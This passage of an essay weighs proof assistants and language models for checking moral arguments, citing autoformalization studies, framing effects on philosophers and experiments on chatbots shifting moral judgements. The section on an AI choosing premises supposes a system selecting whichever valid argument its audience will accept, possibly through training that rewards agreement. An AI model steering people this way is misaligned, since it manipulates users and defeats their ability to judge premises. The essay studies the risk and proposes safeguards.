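GAAR needs an existing argument to work from. An AI system could also search for new conditional moral results, and impossibility theorems are a natural target. Their mathematics is often easier than what undergraduates learn, but it is hard to find principles whose conflict reveals something new.

A blogger who made this case tried it out by asking three sessions of Claude for new impossibility proofs, with different guidance each time. The published account, which doesn't name the version of Claude, includes the blogger's assessment of each result:

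| What Claude set out to prove | The blogger's assessment |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about which moral theory is right offers no escape from Arrhenius's impossibility theorem | Somewhat interesting, but intuitively obvious |
| A theory that values both welfare and the relief of people's most severe complaints either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale | Uninteresting, because the definition of relieving complaints does all the work |
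| No AI agent can meet five reasonable requirements for good behaviour at once | Uninteresting, because it is a special case of Sen's liberal paradox |

A commenter who had used language models for formal philosophy was harsher. Arrhenius's theorem applies to any ranking of populations, including one that combines several theories someone is torn between, so there was hardly anything left to prove. Claude had added an axiom called Agreement, which the proof never used. It first wrote that Agreement played almost no role, then that it was needed to block a way out of the impossibility, and finally that the impossibility holds without it. In another proof, an axiom applied only to populations that differ by at most some fixed amount, but Claude illustrated this restriction with examples introduced by "e.g." instead of defining it. Any two populations differ by *some* amount, so it is unclear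 whether the restriction excludes anything.

A proof assistant would have required an exact axiom in place of the examples, and a pruning step like GAAR's would have deleted the idle premise Agreement. The published Isabelle proof of Gewirth's argument also contains an idle premise, so this fault isn't peculiar to language models. But neither tool would have shown that the first result is obvious or that the third follows from a theorem of 1970. Claude was better at judging its results than at choosing which ones to look for. Without being asked, it noted that the second proof depended only on a definition and that the third result was a special case of a known one.

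Three informal sessions with an unidentified version of Claude are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, one of which Alpöge used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The commenter was surprised that the model's skill in mathematics hadn't carried over to formal philosophy, and suggested two reasons. First, developers can train a model on mathematical problems because a program can grade the answers, but grading philosophical answers this way is much harder. Second, the text that models learn from contains little bad mathematical reasoning but a great deal of bad philosophical reasoning. Both reasons still apply to newer models, but they may matter less as models improve. Repeating the test with a current model and a proof assistant would take little effort.

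### Evidence from other subjects

Once a model has listed the premises, it could also assess whether they are true. Ryu and colleagues tested this on peer reviews. Fifteen graduate students annotated reviews of 40 AI papers, including 1,748 premises that AAR had extracted from the reviewers' criticisms. Eight leading models of 2025 then rated the same material. Their agreement with the students was moderate, at 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was significantly higher when the models rated each premise separately than when they rated a whole criticism.

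That last finding supports splitting arguments into premises. The students had the same difficulty with whole criticisms, and their verdicts diverged when a criticism mixed true and false premises. However, these premises were claims such as that a paper lacks a certain experiment, which one can often settle by reading the paper. One can't settle whether saving lives justifies animal testing by looking it up in a document.

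A model can also check the structure of an argument map. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, started with 112 short texts for which people had drawn the correct maps. They planted one defect at a time, such as a circle of claims that support each other or an arrow from a nonexistent statement. They then asked a small, fast model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to review each map three times. It found nearly all the defects, including 97 percent of the circles.

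The model wrongly objected to 11 of the 112 correct maps, and for about 6 percent it changed its verdict between identical requests. It was especially likely to object to maps with exceptions, because it sometimes mistook a statement that blocks an argument for one that supports it. That mistake is serious in moral debate, where many objections have the form "yes, unless…". An ordinary program checked the same structural properties without error in about a thousandth of a second, while the model took nearly three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak conclude that exact programs should check whatever they can and that models should review only the rest. The rest includes whether a map matches the text, which they didn't test.

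They also found a kind of error that neither the program nor the model could detect. When the model drew maps itself, it had to name the type of each argument without a list of permitted types, and in 24 of the 112 maps it made some up. With a list, the program could have caught every invented type.

### The assumptions behind Aumann's agreement theorem

The most publicised case of a machine finding a hidden assumption comes from economics. In 1976 Robert Aumann published a theorem that rational people can't agree to disagree. If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then their current probabilities are equal. "Common knowledge" means that both people know these probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on indefinitely.

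Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, put the theorem through its Lean-based system. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* that the system flagged an assumption Aumann had stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, a Harvard economist who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked colleagues about it, and they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew it. Lichtenberg doesn't say what the assumption was. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, the public collection of the Lean files, contains both the system's raw output and a final version that people cleaned up by hand.

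Aumann did prove the theorem, though from more assumptions than the usual statement mentions, so Lichtenberg goes too far in writing that nobody had mathematically proved it before. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, had already identified four of these assumptions in 2014. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update it by the standard rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that both people update only on truths. Lederman weakened each assumption in turn and found countermodels in which two people share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, yet disagree.

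In the comments on his blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson asked what the Lean proof had taught anyone, since people had known for half a century that the theorem requires a common prior. A reader answered that the two priors only have to agree on one number, the probability of the event given what is common knowledge.

It is easy to see why. Let *E* be the event, and let *C* be everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. If Ann's current probability for *E* is commonly known to be *q*, then she would have arrived at *q* whatever she had privately learned, as long as it was compatible with *C*. So *q* was already her probability given *C* alone. (If you would put the chance of rain at 30 percent whichever forecast you read, you should put it at 30 percent before reading any.) For the same reason, Bob's current probability *r* is his prior probability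 given *C*. Writing μ for the priors,

*q* = *r* if and only if μ_Ann(*E* | *C*) = μ_Bob(*E* | *C*).

Given the rest of the set-up, the weaker premise is therefore equivalent to the conclusion. This makes it exactly what is required, but also close to a restatement of the theorem, much like GAAR's connecting premise. The common-prior assumption is stronger than necessary, but people can debate whether it holds for rational people without thinking about the theorem. A machine that always looked for the weakest sufficient premise would tend to find premises that are hard to judge independently of the conclusion.

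A more informative way to weaken assumptions is to rebuild the theorem from different ones. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) derives an agreement theorem without a common prior or the usual model of what people know. It starts from a family of probabilities, each relative to a piece of information, and rules for how these probabilities fit together.

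Kominers hopes that a library of such formal results will make arguments in competition law more precise, because courts rely on measures that come from economic models. Brian Albrecht, an economist who uses Lean in his work on competition law, would welcome the library. But he told Lichtenberg that the big disputes in that field are about which companies compete with each other and where the boundaries of a market lie, not about what follows from a model. He doesn't think AI can formalise the disputed questions yet. Whether abortion is relevantly similar to contraception is the same sort of question.

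## Does the checked premise say what the reader thinks it says?

A proof assistant checks formulas, but the people who judge the premises usually read sentences. If a formula and the sentence describing it differ in meaning, people may accept a premise that the proof never used. Such mismatches also occur in mathematics, where researchers have measured how common they are.

### What Lean's axiom report lists

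A short Lean command prints every axiom that a theorem's proof uses, directly or through earlier theorems. In ordinary mathematics the list contains at most three standard axioms. Roughly, they state that logically equivalent statements are equal, that one may treat related objects as equal by grouping them together, and that one may pick an element from any nonempty collection. In examples that Colboubrani (2025) collected on Lean's chat forum, the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 uses none of these axioms, some theorems use one, and others use all three.

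Any other entry needs checking. According to the Lean reference manual, "sorryAx" means that the proof, or something it relies on, is unfinished. If the entry is an axiom the user has added, the theorem is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

This makes the axiom report a simple way to audit conditional moral results. If someone declared Singer's four premises as axioms, the report for his conclusion would list only the ones the proof used. But the report omits premises that are written into the theorem's statement as assumptions. Pechersky and Rute (2022) discuss a Lean theorem that derives 3 = 4 from the assumption that 1 = 2. Its axiom report is empty because the assumption is part of the theorem's statement. Similarly, a moral theorem of the form "if these premises hold, then…" can have an empty report, however disputed its premises are.

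The report also covers only one proof. *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains that the command searches the text of the given proof, not its logical content. If someone needlessly used the axiom of choice to prove 1 + 1 = 2, the report would list that axiom. The Isabelle proof of Gewirth's argument cites essential agency in a step that doesn't need it, so a report of this kind would list it too. The listed premises are enough for the conclusion, but showing that one of them is necessary requires a countermodel or a reversal.

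### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose someone wants to formalise the claim that people who spend money never end up in debt. They write that for all amounts *a* and *b*, the balance *a* − *b* is at least 0. The claim is false, since a person with £2 who spends £3 owes £1. But if they declare *a* and *b* to be natural numbers, Lean uses a subtraction that stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The formal statement is then true, though it would be false for integers. Lean accepts a one-line proof of it, and the axiom report is empty.

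Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for traps like this in five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI systems. Their programs issued 4,833 warnings for about 10,000 problems. For 398 of these, the program could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. (These figures aren't error rates, because the audit counted several overlapping versions of the same collections.)

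Some faults in the formal statements made problems impossible to solve. Two AI provers solved none of 20 faulty problems, but after people corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Other faults made problems too easy. The AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of number 124 on a list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but this version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and nobody had noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

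Checking statements is much less work than checking proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes a 249-page release by OpenAI in August 2026. The release's Lean files declare only the three standard axioms, and a reader checking the translation into Lean has twelve formal statements to read.

### How often translations go wrong

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested in *SHADOWBENCH* whether AI systems can translate 178 theorems and their proofs, at postgraduate to research level, into Lean. To check a translated theorem's meaning, they first prepared a set of consequences of the intended theorem that together imply it. For example, if the theorem is that every number of some kind is even and positive, the consequences could be that each is even and that each is positive. A translation passes if it implies every consequence and the consequences together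 imply it. A translation that omits "positive" fails the first condition, and one that adds "and prime" fails the second.

The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and some extra Lean tools, produced 110 translations that Lean accepted, but only 20 of them passed the test. So the other 90 were not the theorems the system had been asked to translate. The test seems reliable, since it agreed with experts in 98.8 percent of cases.

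Short statements are much easier. On a set of undergraduate exercises, Lean accepted 96.5 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's translations, and 90.6 percent were also correct. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer statements in their own set, which also needed four or five auxiliary definitions each, while the exercises needed none. Systems are also improving. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) gave each system four attempts at a different set of research-level problems. Their tool raised Claude Code's share of correct translations from 41.9 to 79.8 percent.

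These studies use true theorems, but checking whether an argument works also requires a translator that preserves its mistakes. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a language model alter each one to make it false. They gave both versions to eight translators, and an automatic prover then tried to prove or refute the translations. If the prover can prove the translation of a false step, the translator has silently corrected the mistake.

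All four models trained specifically for this kind of translation often repaired mistakes. The one that translated correct steps best also did this most often on the harder problems. In one example, a false claim began from a number *x* with 3ˣ = 5. The translator made *x* a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies the equation, the claim became trivially true. For the correct version of the same step, it had let *x* be any real number. The four general-purpose models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, repaired mistakes much less often.

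A similar pattern appears in proofs written by students. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts found that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2 percent) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19 percent). In twelve cases it had fixed a small slip because Lean would otherwise have rejected the formula. It had also turned vague steps into stronger claims than the students meant, which is worrying for ethics, where many premises are vague.

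Everyday language is closer than mathematics to moral argument. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) had a language model translate simple inferences, taken from a collection of everyday sentences, into Isabelle. With the best method, Isabelle accepted 99.7 percent of the translations, but no method produced translations that were both accepted and faithful more than 66.3 percent of the time. The same model that wrote the translations judged whether they were faithful.

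### Can a model judge the translation?

Expert judgement is expensive, so many researchers ask language models whether a translation is faithful. Han and colleagues tested a panel of three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4), each of which voted three times. Fewer than a quarter of the translations that the panel approved were correct, and it approved only 9 percent of the correct ones. The panel agreed with the experts 78.5 percent of the time. A panel that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 82 percent of the time, because most of the translations were wrong.

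Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, sorted translation errors into 28 types and planted them in correct translations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 85 percent of these faulty translations, but only 49 percent of a separate collection of naturally occurring errors. GPT-5.2 detected 87 percent of the natural errors, but 45 percent of its objections were mistaken. Ammanamanchi and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of errors, but that about three in four of its alarms were false. They therefore recommend using models to decide what human experts should look at first.

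Newer models may be better judges. But a judge that does well on planted errors may still miss half of the real ones, so anyone who relies on a model judge for moral arguments should test it on real mistranslations of moral arguments.

### Why moral words are harder

Mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem is supposed to say, so an expert can recognise a wrong translation. But experts still have some choice in how to translate a theorem. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, give the example "*f* is a constant function", which could mean that all values of *f* are equal, or that there is some value that *f* always takes. The two meanings differ only in degenerate cases, such as a function with no inputs and no possible outputs.

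The readings of a moral word can differ in the cases people argue about. For instance, whether the mere addition paradox arises can depend on which of three readings of "best" one chooses. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things a translator needs: a standard for when a sentence and a formula mean the same, and a practical test that approximates it. The studies above are about the quality of the test, but in ethics people also disagree about the standard.

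Ethics also has no equivalent of Mathlib in which readers could look up an agreed definition of "harm". In mathematics, people could compare Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's manual recommends this kind of comparison for any proof that might be misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. A short proof in ethics also gives no reason to recheck the formal statement, because a valid moral argument often needs only two or three steps. In mathematics, a trivial proof of a famous open problem makes people suspicious of the formal statement.

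Formal languages catch some ambiguities. Take the old joke that nothing is better than lasting happiness, and a sandwich is better than nothing, so a sandwich is better than lasting happiness. In a formal language, the first premise becomes "there is no *x* such that *x* is better than lasting happiness" and the second compares having a sandwich with having no food, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Translation exposes the ambiguity because "nothing" is a logical word, and the translator has to spell out its role. But a translator can write "harm" as a single undefined symbol, and Lean will check the proof without any information about what the symbol means.

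### A shift in the meaning of "harm"

Derek Parfit made the following kind of case famous. A couple know that if they conceive a child this month, the child will have a painful chronic illness, though also a life worth living. If they wait two months, they will have a different child, who will be healthy. They don't wait. Suppose that nobody else is affected, and consider this argument:

1. An act is wrong only if it harms somebody.
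2. Conceiving now harms nobody, because the child would otherwise never have existed.

Conclusion: conceiving now is not wrong.

If "harm" is one symbol, the argument is valid and Lean will accept it. But the word has at least two reasonable readings. On the first, an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the second, an act harms people if it puts them into a bad condition, such as pain or illness. A reader may accept premise 1 while thinking of pain and illness, and then accept premise 2 because the child isn't worse off than otherwise. The word occurs twice and has two readings, so there are four combinations:

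| "Harm" in premise 1 | "Harm" in premise 2 | Does the conclusion follow? | Premises that the case puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse off | Worse off | Yes | Premise 1, for anyone who thinks the couple should have waited |
| Bad condition | Bad condition | Yes | Premise 2, because the child is ill |
| Bad condition | Worse off | No | Neither |
| Worse off | Bad condition | No | Both |

The third row describes the reader who accepted each premise separately. The couple's situation is a countermodel. Conceiving now leaves nobody worse off but puts somebody into a bad condition, so both premises hold even if the act is wrong. A proof assistant has certified that the two premises entail the conclusion, but as this reader understands them, they don't support it.

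An AI translator could easily hide this problem by using one symbol for both readings. The proof would fail with two symbols, so revising until the proof succeeds favors using one, much as the mathematical translators repaired false steps.

### Translating back and comparing translations

One remedy is to translate the formula back into prose. In Garg's library of economics papers, a model that hasn't seen the paper translates the Lean statement into ordinary mathematical prose, and a second model compares the result with the original. People can then compare the two versions themselves. Garg warns that the same family of models performs all of these steps, so the model that checks the translation may repeat the mistakes of the model that produced it. Wang and colleagues add that translating back can hide an error, so that a wrong formula appears to match the original.

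For the argument about the couple, the method would fail in a simpler way. It would translate the symbol for harm back into the word "harm", and both premises would look perfect. It helps to require a definition for every moral term and to use that definition in place of the term in the prose version. Premise 1 would then be about bad conditions and premise 2 about being worse off than otherwise, and most readers would notice the difference.

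Another remedy is to have several translators work independently and compare their translations, but checking for logical equivalence isn't enough. Yu and colleagues point out that "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's Last Theorem are logically equivalent, since Lean can prove both. A common automatic test of equivalence accepted 94 to 96 percent of unrelated pairs like this one. Any two proved conditional moral results are equivalent for the same reason, so comparing them as wholes can't show whether they mean the same thing.

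Yu and colleagues' own method compares premises with premises and conclusion with conclusion. It accepted none of the unrelated pairs and none of a set of small edits that changed a statement's meaning, while a model-based scorer had accepted 42 percent of those edits. But if all the translators write "harm" as one undefined symbol, their versions will match and none will reveal the shift in meaning. Disagreement between translators is therefore more informative than agreement, because it suggests that a word has more than one reading.

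Xu and colleagues proved that when a system revises its work until the checks pass, a correct formalisation can become wrong only after some check has wrongly rejected it. An unreliable judge of faithfulness, such as a model asked to send back bad reconstructions, can therefore introduce errors as well as fix them.

### Testing definitions and publishing the readings

The method of Han and colleagues suggests a test for moral definitions. Before using a definition of harm, one can apply it to cases where most people are confident of the answer:

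| Case | "Worse off" | "Bad condition" |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon saves a patient's life with an operation that causes weeks of pain | No harm | Harm |
| A thief takes a winning lottery ticket that its wealthy owner had forgotten | Harm | No harm |
| A poisoner makes somebody ill, but another person would otherwise have given the same dose | No harm | Harm |

Most people would probably say that the surgeon does no harm overall and that the thief and the poisoner do. The first definition gets the poisoner wrong, and the second gets the other two wrong. This is useful to know before accepting a premise about harm, but the test is weaker than the mathematical one it is modelled on. Han and colleagues knew the intended theorem, so they could prove that their list of consequences determined it completely. No list of cases determines what "harm" means, and people who disagree about a case will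 disagree about which definition passed. Someone could also say that the surgeon causes harm but is justified in doing so.

Finally, whoever publishes a conditional moral result can also publish the readings under which it fails. A program could produce the four-row table above by trying every combination of readings. The number of combinations grows fast, and six occurrences of ambiguous words with three readings each give 729. A solver could check these quickly, but the full table would be too long for most readers.

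A shorter way to report a shift is to state the extra premise that would make the mixed version valid. In the couple's case, the premise is that if an act leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, it puts nobody into a bad condition. People can judge this premise like any other, and the surgeon's operation is a counterexample. However, a program can find such premises only for readings that someone has thought to list. For example, neither table includes the reading of "harm" as leaving people worse off than they were *before* the act, though a solver could check it quickly if it were added.

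## How reliably do people judge moral premises?

Even if the formalisation is faithful and every reader takes "harm" in the same sense, people still have to decide whether the premises are true, which is the only task the proposal leaves them. If their verdict on a premise depends on something irrelevant, such as which example they read first, so does their reason for accepting the conclusion.

### The doctrine of double effect

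The best-known evidence concerns the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Philosophers often discuss the doctrine using two cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. The doctrine would justify this judgment, because the man's death is the means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect.

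Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented such cases in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Among the philosophers, 54 percent of those who saw Switch first rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 73 percent of those who saw Push first. Opinions about pushing are fairly stable, but people who have just condemned it tend to condemn flipping the switch too. The other two groups shifted by about as much, and so did the 91 philosophers with a PhD and a competence in ethics (from 50 to 75 percent).

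The researchers asked about the doctrine itself at the end, after all the philosophers had read the same cases in different orders. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of those who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. Another pair of cases concerned moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl. When the order of both pairs encouraged philosophers to judge the cases within each pair differently, 70 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent when both orders encouraged them to judge the cases alike. Among the ethics specialists, the figures were 62 and 29 percent.

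The order of the cases didn't affect what non-philosophers thought of the doctrine, perhaps because they didn't connect it with the cases. The philosophers did make the connection, and some of them apparently chose a principle to fit verdicts they had already given. In a conditional moral result, the principle is supposed to support the verdict.

Two groups of philosophers with the same information ended up with different views of the doctrine, so the reasoning went wrong in at least one group. This is true even if they were reasoning about consistency and trying to match their judgement of the case they read first. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell cite these experiments as evidence that such reasoning changes people's moral opinions, but *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* criticises that reading.

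Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds the result puzzling. Philosophers have taught these cases and may have published on them, so one would expect them to repeat their usual opinion, whatever the order. Rini suspects that those who didn't were giving passing reactions, which philosophers wouldn't use to build a theory. Rini also says that the order affected only 42 percent of philosophers and 34 percent of ethicists. But these figures are differences between two groups, so they measure net change. If the order moved some philosophers in the opposite direction, it affected more than 42 percent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out more generally that comparing separate groups can't establish how widespread such effects are.

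### The attempt to make the effect go away

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) repeated the experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, you pull a lever that drops the man through a trap door into the boxcar's path. The researchers asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

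The order still mattered. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), flipping the switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The effect was no smaller in the reflection group, although people in that group took about twice as long to answer. It was also no smaller among the 40 percent of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these cases and the doctrine. This counts against Rini's explanation, at least for judgements about cases.

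The effect on the doctrine, however, did not replicate. 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 62 percent after seeing the other case first. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 in the expected one, which excludes the 16 points found in 2012. Unlike the first experiment, the later one had no moral luck cases and put some unrelated disaster cases just before the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the first result was a fluke.

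Swapping Push for Drop did affect which principles people endorsed. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32 percent said that harming someone face to face is morally *better* than harming them in a less personal way, compared with 22 percent of those who had read Push. Among non-philosophers, 60 percent endorsed double effect after reading Push and 50 percent after reading Drop. That difference is hard to justify, because the man's death is a means in both cases.

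Irrelevant features of an example can change which principles people accept, but the most dramatic finding hasn't been replicated and nobody can yet predict when the effect will occur. There is firmer evidence that such features change judgments about particular cases. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five ways of framing a moral question and found that they influenced moral philosophers as well as laypeople. The effect looked somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

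### Are principles easier to judge than cases?

The proposal would be stronger if people judged general principles more consistently than particular acts. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, about half of the ratings changed, and 14 percent moved from one side of the scale to the other. For agreement with general moral statements, they cite correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 from one earlier study and 0.46 to 0.75 from another. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared dilemmas and questionnaire items directly and found them about equally stable. People who changed their answers mostly didn't seem to have done so for a reason.

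An argument also depends on several premises at once. Suppose each verdict has a 14 percent chance of reversing within a week, independently of the others. Someone who accepts all four of Singer's premises today would then have only about a 55 percent chance (0.86⁴) of still accepting all four next week. The real figure must be higher, since hardly anyone will change their mind about starvation being bad. But the more disputable premises an argument has, the less likely people are to keep accepting all of them.

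People judge one kind of premise quite reliably, namely claims that a fact counts for or against an act. James Andow asked people about such claims, for example whether the death of an innocent bystander counts against pushing them. Framing had little or no effect on the answers, but in one experiment only 72 percent agreed that the death counts against pushing. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that the others had taken the statement as a verdict on the whole act. When Dabbagh made the wording clearer, agreement rose to about 90 percent, roughly the share of participants who could work out which of three people is the smallest.

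Premises like these don't entail much. One death counts against pushing and the five deaths it would prevent count in favour, but it doesn't follow that you should push or that you shouldn't. The argument also needs a premise about which reason is weightier, and that is the one people will dispute. Many arguments in the debate about climate engineering likewise relied on an unstated premise that the other side had no weightier reasons.

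### An AI that chooses the premises

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, an AI system might be trying to persuade people of a conclusion. Since a conclusion can have several minimal premise sets, the system could present the one its audience will most readily accept. This is a problem because false conclusions also follow from many premise sets, each containing at least one false premise.

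Suppose a system has 20 valid arguments for a false conclusion, and a careful reader has a 90 percent chance of spotting the false premise in any one of them. If these chances are independent, the reader has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, chance of missing the false premise in at least one argument. If the system could predict which argument the reader would accept, it could show them only that one. A reader who is very good at judging randomly chosen premises may therefore do very badly when the system chooses them. Training that rewards the system for getting people to agree could have this result even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

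Wording can also affect how people judge a moral case. In their 2015 paper, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. They also used a similar case about a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79 percent chose it when they were described by how many would die.

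A translator would normally turn "200 of the 800 will be saved" and "600 of the 800 will die" into equivalent formulas, so a proof that works for one sentence works for the other. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people interpret the first sentence as "*at least* 200 will be saved". If so, the two sentences differ in meaning and the responses may be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because the same wording influenced responses much less when it came second.

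A system could also influence whether people accept Singer's principle by choosing which example to show first. Beginning with the drowning child could encourage them to accept it, while beginning with a parent who has to cancel a child's music lessons could encourage them to reject it.

### How much language models shift moral judgements

In two experiments from 2026, people discussed moral cases with a model that had been told what to argue for. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave one version of GPT-4o deontological principles, which judge acts by whether they follow moral rules, and another utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their consequences. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again. The researchers used the answers to estimate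 how strongly each person leaned towards rules and towards consequences.

| Difference between the groups, in standard deviations | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination (higher with the deontological model) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian inclination (higher with the utilitarian model) | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Nobody in this experiment talked to a neutral model, but each version increased only the inclination it argued for, which wouldn't happen if people had changed just because they saw the dilemmas again. It is less clear that they adopted a new principle, since the final test used the same 20 dilemmas and they may have remembered their answers. A second experiment suggests that something more general changed, because the effect carried over to opinions about social policies.

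Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating and four with a neutral one. For acts that people had rated as very immoral, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later (effect sizes of 0.83 to 1.05). For acts they had rated as mildly immoral, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later, with an immediate effect size of 1.58 based on only 26 people. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, so the researchers infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

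The persuasive chatbot lowered ratings that were above the middle of the scale and raised those below it. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which could explain the change, but Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule this out. The comparison with the neutral chatbot isn't enough to rule it out, because ratings in that condition started near the middle and had less room to drift.

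Both experiments measured judgements about cases after a conversation, not acceptance of premises in a checked argument. People might be more careful with a short list of premises than in a conversation, or less careful if they extend their trust in the proof to the premises.

### Safeguards against selection

One safeguard is to show people a rival premise set that supports the opposite conclusion. In the example of the five sommeliers, a person who saw only the justification for Chianti wouldn't have known that an equally valid one supported a tie. The rival set should come from someone who wants to defend the other conclusion, because the system that produced the first set could choose a weak rival. Seeing alternatives side by side also changes how people judge them. In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people's judgments of which of two acts is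 more moral can reverse depending on how they evaluate the acts and what task they use to do it (*Moral preference reversals*). When the two methods give different results, it isn't obvious which one to trust.

Another party could also word the premises. The cheapest choice would be a second language model, but models are sensitive to presentation too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Sachdeva, 2026) rewrote 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum without changing the underlying moral issue. The verdicts of four now-outdated models shifted systematically when the rewritten story contained persuasive cues, such as a mention of what other people thought.

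Giving different readers different wordings of the same premise might work better. If 32 percent accept it in one wording and 79 percent in the other, then at least 47 percent would answer differently depending on which they saw, and it would be wrong to report that people accept the premise. Giving each reader both wordings would reveal less, because in the 2015 experiment people's second answers moved towards their first. The same method can test the order of examples, but *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* warns that reversing two cases makes it hard to identify what caused an effect, so some readers should see each example alone. These tests help a public body find out whether a premise has stable support, but they don't help a single reader decide whether it is true.

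That reader would probably benefit most from seeing what a premise implies in other cases, such as the coat for Singer's principle. A machine could work out and check these implications. But the choice of cases can mislead, as Push and Drop did. People could limit this by drawing up a standard list of test cases before anyone knows which conclusion is at stake. Readers may then reject a premise because they dislike what it implies, which can be reasonable.

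These safeguards would have to be very good. Even if they raised the careful reader's chance of spotting a false premise from 90 to 99 percent, a system with 20 arguments to choose from would still have about an 18 percent chance of having at least one that got past the reader.

### Are mathematical axioms any better?

In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues that the axioms of mathematics are neither more self-evident nor less disputed than moral principles. This is the fair comparison because a proof in either subject only derives a conclusion from premises.

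Mathematicians do dispute some of their premises. Many objected to the axiom of choice after Ernst Zermelo stated it in 1904. Constructivists reject the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. Set theorists disagree about which further axioms to adopt, if any. The Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson doubted ordinary mathematical induction. In 2011 he announced a proof that arithmetic is inconsistent, but withdrew it after Terence Tao found an error.

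Most mathematicians use the standard axioms without hesitation, so one could object that doubts about them are rare, while moral disagreement is widespread. But most mathematicians never work on foundations, so their agreement may just reflect what they learned as students. And if rare doubts don't matter, some moral claims are in an equally good position, for example that it is wrong to torture children for fun.

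Others reply that mathematics gets support from its success in science, an argument associated with the philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam. This gives mathematics a kind of evidence that moral principles don't seem to have. However, this evidence supports only the mathematics that science needs, which doesn't seem to include the more disputed parts of set theory.

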